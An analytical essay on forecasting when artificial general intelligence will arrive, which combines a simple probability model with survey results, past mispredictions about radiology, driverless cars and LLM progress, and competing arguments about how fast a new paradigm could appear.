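People are already forecasting when general intelligence will arrive, although nobody can yet examine a finished household robot to see where its ability came from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the question of whether scaling is enough as "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". If LLMs turn out not to be a route to general intelligence, how much a forecast date changes depends on how soon a replacement could arrive.

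### A forecast with two cases

Let r be the chance that LLMs are a route to general intelligence. Let a be the chance that general intelligence arrives by some year if they are, and b the chance that it arrives by then if they aren't. The overall chance is

P = r·a + (1 − r)·b.

In an invented example for 2035, a is 70% and b is only 15%, because somebody would first have to find the right approach. Someone who thinks LLMs are as likely as not to be a route (r = 0.5) gets 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 42.5%. The table shows the results for different values of r, first with b at 15% and then with b much higher.

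| Chance that LLMs are a route (r) | Overall chance by 2035 if b is 15% | Overall chance by 2035 if b is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 52% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 55% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 60% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 65% |
| 90% | 64.5% | 68% |

Going from 10% to 90% confidence in LLMs more than triples the forecast when b is 15%, but adds only 16 percentage points when b is 50%. So two people can disagree almost completely about LLMs and still expect general intelligence at about the same time.

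We can use the same numbers to calculate how much we would learn by waiting. If someone starts with r at 50% and b at 15%, and 2035 ends without general intelligence, r should fall to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.425), or 26%. If general intelligence arrives by then, r should rise to 82%, before counting anything we learn from examining the system.

### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figure on whether current approaches will lead to AGI comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the participants were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical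 about language models achieving AGI*.

News outlets treated this result as a judgment on LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the question was about scaling up LLMs, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view of them. But "current AI approaches" also includes robots that learn by trial and error and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, so people who answered "unlikely" were expressing doubt about more than LLMs.

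"Scaling up" means using the same methods with more data and computing power. Someone who expected an LLM to reach general intelligence once it had new kinds of training, a lasting memory and a robot body to practise with could also have answered "unlikely". The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning training was very new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether it counted as a current approach.

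The 76% may not describe all 475 people either. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other embodied systems. If the same share answered the questions about AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people out of 147.

The best recent source on when AGI will arrive is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree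 that such a system existed.

The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional on it happening before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of it happening by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

A panellist could forecast 2050 because they doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI, or because they expect LLMs to reach it but take decades to master the last few occupations, since even one unmastered occupation would delay the date. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published results don't include the share of panellists who think LLMs are enough.

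An earlier round of the same panel comes closer to showing how the two beliefs are connected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Most panellists who gave high odds thought modest improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean. Those who gave low odds often said that LLMs fundamentally couldn't do it, and several called for entirely new architectures.

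Survey medians can also move quickly. In a large 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, the median date was 2047.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, recalls this as a prediction that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. But Hinton was predicting how well the software would perform, and he based his advice about training on that.

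The ten years Hinton allowed have now passed, and his advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. By then the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for use in radiology. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

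Car and ride-hailing companies made similar forecasts in the same year. Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None of this happened on time. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024.

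Driverless taxis eventually arrived, and Waymo's now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, which is roughly what Americans drive every half hour, at about 3.3 trillion miles a year.

One of the two errors in these forecasts was overrating the technology. A network that reads scans accurately can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy at a hospital whose scans it has never seen, as Mousa reports. For self-driving cars, the difficulty was rare events. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers rarely make fatal mistakes. A car that handled 99.99% of miles without help would still need help every 10,000 miles, which is less than the average American driver covers in a year.

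The other error was to underestimate how much more a job involves than a benchmark measures. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients, advise other doctors and teach. Suppose AI did all the interpreting, and cheaper scans led doctors to order 50% more of them. If the other 64% of the work grew in proportion, hospitals would need almost as many radiologists as before (0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96).

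The two errors affect different parts of a forecast about LLMs. If people are overrating the technology, r is too high. If they are only underestimating the gap between passing a test and doing a job, r can stay the same but a should fall. Radiology gives more support to the second correction, because reading scans was never most of the job. It is weak evidence about whether a system that can also write the report, answer the surgeon's questions and teach the students would have the same trouble.

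Some of what slowed AI's adoption in radiology would not delay AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. The definition requires AGI to be able to outperform professionals, but it doesn't require hospitals to buy it, insurers to cover it or patients to accept it. Forecasts should therefore place mass unemployment later than AGI, possibly by many years.

### Predictions that LLMs would stall

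People have been just as wrong when they underestimated language models. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get A's on them by 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March.

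Forecasters who gave numbers also underestimated progress. The olympiad figures below come from a 2022 tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later checked. The others come from the expert panel described above.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
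| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% (median expert) | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 60% forecast implied that a solution was more likely than not. But spread evenly over 15 years, it amounts to about 6% a year, which leaves less than a 10% chance of a solution by November 2026. The experts who forecast 3.4 hours did so when the record was 1.5 hours, and METR announced the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed.

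Other critics expected progress to flatten out. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science in 2025 that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He blamed the design, in which information passes once through a huge fixed circuit. He argued that such a circuit represents many concepts only approximately, like a glorified lookup table with gaps, and that this is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

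Russell's diagnosis may still explain some of the strange failures of current models, but it did badly as a forecast, partly because models that write out a chain of thought had already overcome the limit of a single pass through the network. By then, Ilya Sutskever was also saying that the gains from pretraining had levelled off. He may have been right, but LLMs kept improving because developers added other training.

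This record doesn't show that sceptics are always wrong, because a claim that LLMs will never do a task can be refuted at any time but never proved right. A list of settled cases will therefore contain mostly refutations. A forecast with a deadline can be settled either way, and the best-known forecast of fast progress, a scenario called AI 2027, has many deadlines. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they revised in July to about 75%. They had been too optimistic, but their error was much smaller than that of the olympiad forecasters, who had been too pessimistic.

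### How soon a replacement could come

Unless b is small, general intelligence could arrive soon even if LLMs aren't a route to it. Many people take "LLMs aren't a route" to mean that general intelligence is far off, but some of those most doubtful about LLMs don't think b is small.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, expects LLMs to plateau before general intelligence. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, he also doubts that developers can turn LLM training into real continual learning. Yet he thinks a different algorithm, closer to how the brain learns, could reach general intelligence within years and with little warning. In *Foom and Doom 1* he argues that most of the work is in making such an algorithm useful at all. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence might take no more than about 30 person-years of research.

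His reason is that LLMs get much of their ability by imitating people, so they become useful long before they can work everything out for themselves. An algorithm that has to learn from its own experience would look unimpressive until its way of learning was nearly right, and then improve at everything. He also thinks the human brain uses much less computation than today's LLMs. If so, the computers such an algorithm would need already exist. Both claims are controversial, and a forecaster who rejects either should expect more warning.

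The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion with much weaker assumptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the LLM, which he dates to 2017, or as deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance of lasting at least another s years is

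t / (t + s).

With t = 9 for LLMs, there is an even chance that the next such breakthrough comes within nine years. The chance reaches 25% when t/(t + s) = 0.75, which gives s = t/3, or three years. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, t is 16, so the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who reject LLMs as a route to general intelligence should put 25% on a new paradigm within three to five years.

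This rule is a reasonable starting point if we know nothing else, but its answer depends on which breakthroughs are on the list. Alexander also lists chain of thought, from 2024, so we would expect another breakthrough of that size in two years. The list jumps from 1967 to 2010, so someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next breakthrough in 1985, 25 years too early. The next breakthrough also may not be the missing one. If there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years and a 50% chance that it is the right one, the chance of finding the right one in that time is only 12.5%, and that doesn't allow any time to develop it.

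Alexander thinks the development could be fast. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He also expects that if LLMs stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then continue.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, is less confident that the alternatives are well developed. He complained that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", partly because LLMs had drawn people and money away from other approaches (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). If he is right, b is lower than it would have been, because there are fewer half-developed ideas to fall back on. The billions that investors have since put into the companies of Silver, LeCun and Sutskever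 should have offset some of this loss.

LLMs could also help find their own replacement. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

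Other people shortened their forecasts too. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected AI's inability to learn on the job to hold it back until about 2032. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

An AI researcher of this kind wouldn't need to be generally intelligent. It could be bad at nursing or running a school and still discover the algorithm that a more general system needs. In that case b rises as LLMs improve, and the date depends less and less on whether LLMs are themselves a route to general intelligence.

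This won't work if discovering a new paradigm takes an ability that LLMs lack. If Zahavy is right that LLMs can't make a leap like Einstein's, a million automated researchers might rapidly improve existing methods without finding a new paradigm. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argues that most people have such short forecasts only because LLMs have succeeded, so someone who thinks LLMs will plateau has no obvious reason to expect anything better within five or ten years. The commenter adds that neuroscience is already a fairly old field.

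### The case for almost no chance

Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1% in October 2025. Bouchard's definition requires an AGI to match people in reliability, creativity and adapting to new problems, and to learn from as few examples as they do. A system that could do every office job after training on 20 trillion tokens would not qualify, although it would probably meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

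Bouchard argues that benchmarks overstate LLMs' abilities because developers choose tests that current models can partly solve and that software can mark. Real work is a better test, and LLMs had achieved little in it. In one METR study, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. Training text was running out, more computing power was getting too expensive, and there was no source of data comparable to the internet for training models to act as agents. A new paradigm would have to appear and then go from a first idea to a working AGI in seven years, which Bouchard considers extremely unlikely.

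Several of the supporting claims have held up poorly. Bouchard did not expect agents to improve rapidly, and suggested testing LLMs on a video game they had never seen or asking them for a new scientific discovery. A year later, Astra was finishing unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and AI systems were proving famous theorems. The demand for human-like learning from few examples and the point about marking have held up much better.

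In reply to the argument about seven years, Byrnes wrote that LLMs in 2018 were little more than a paper or two, and that the best AI could not pass a science test for thirteen-year-olds. It would have sounded absurd then to predict that within seven years LLMs would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve new olympiad problems. He added that a new paradigm would start with far more computing power and better software. Another commenter, titotal, objected that much of that software is designed for the current approach, and Byrnes agreed that only some of it would carry over.

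Bouchard answered that the comparison works against Byrnes. If LLMs are a route to AGI, seven years were not enough, since they had not reached it by 2025. If they aren't, their progress shows that a paradigm can advance a lot in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks seven years will probably be enough. But Byrnes was arguing only that the range of possible times should be wide, and his example supports that.

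Putting the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% takes much more than a good case against LLMs. The chance that LLMs are a route and AGI arrives by then (r·a) has to be tiny, and so does the chance that they aren't and it arrives anyway ((1 − r)·b). Someone who gives LLMs a 5% chance of being a route, and AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2032 if they are, already has 0.25% before considering any alternative. Bouchard was "upwards of 95%" confident in the estimate. Even at 98% confidence, a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if the estimate is wrong would add 0.2% on its own.
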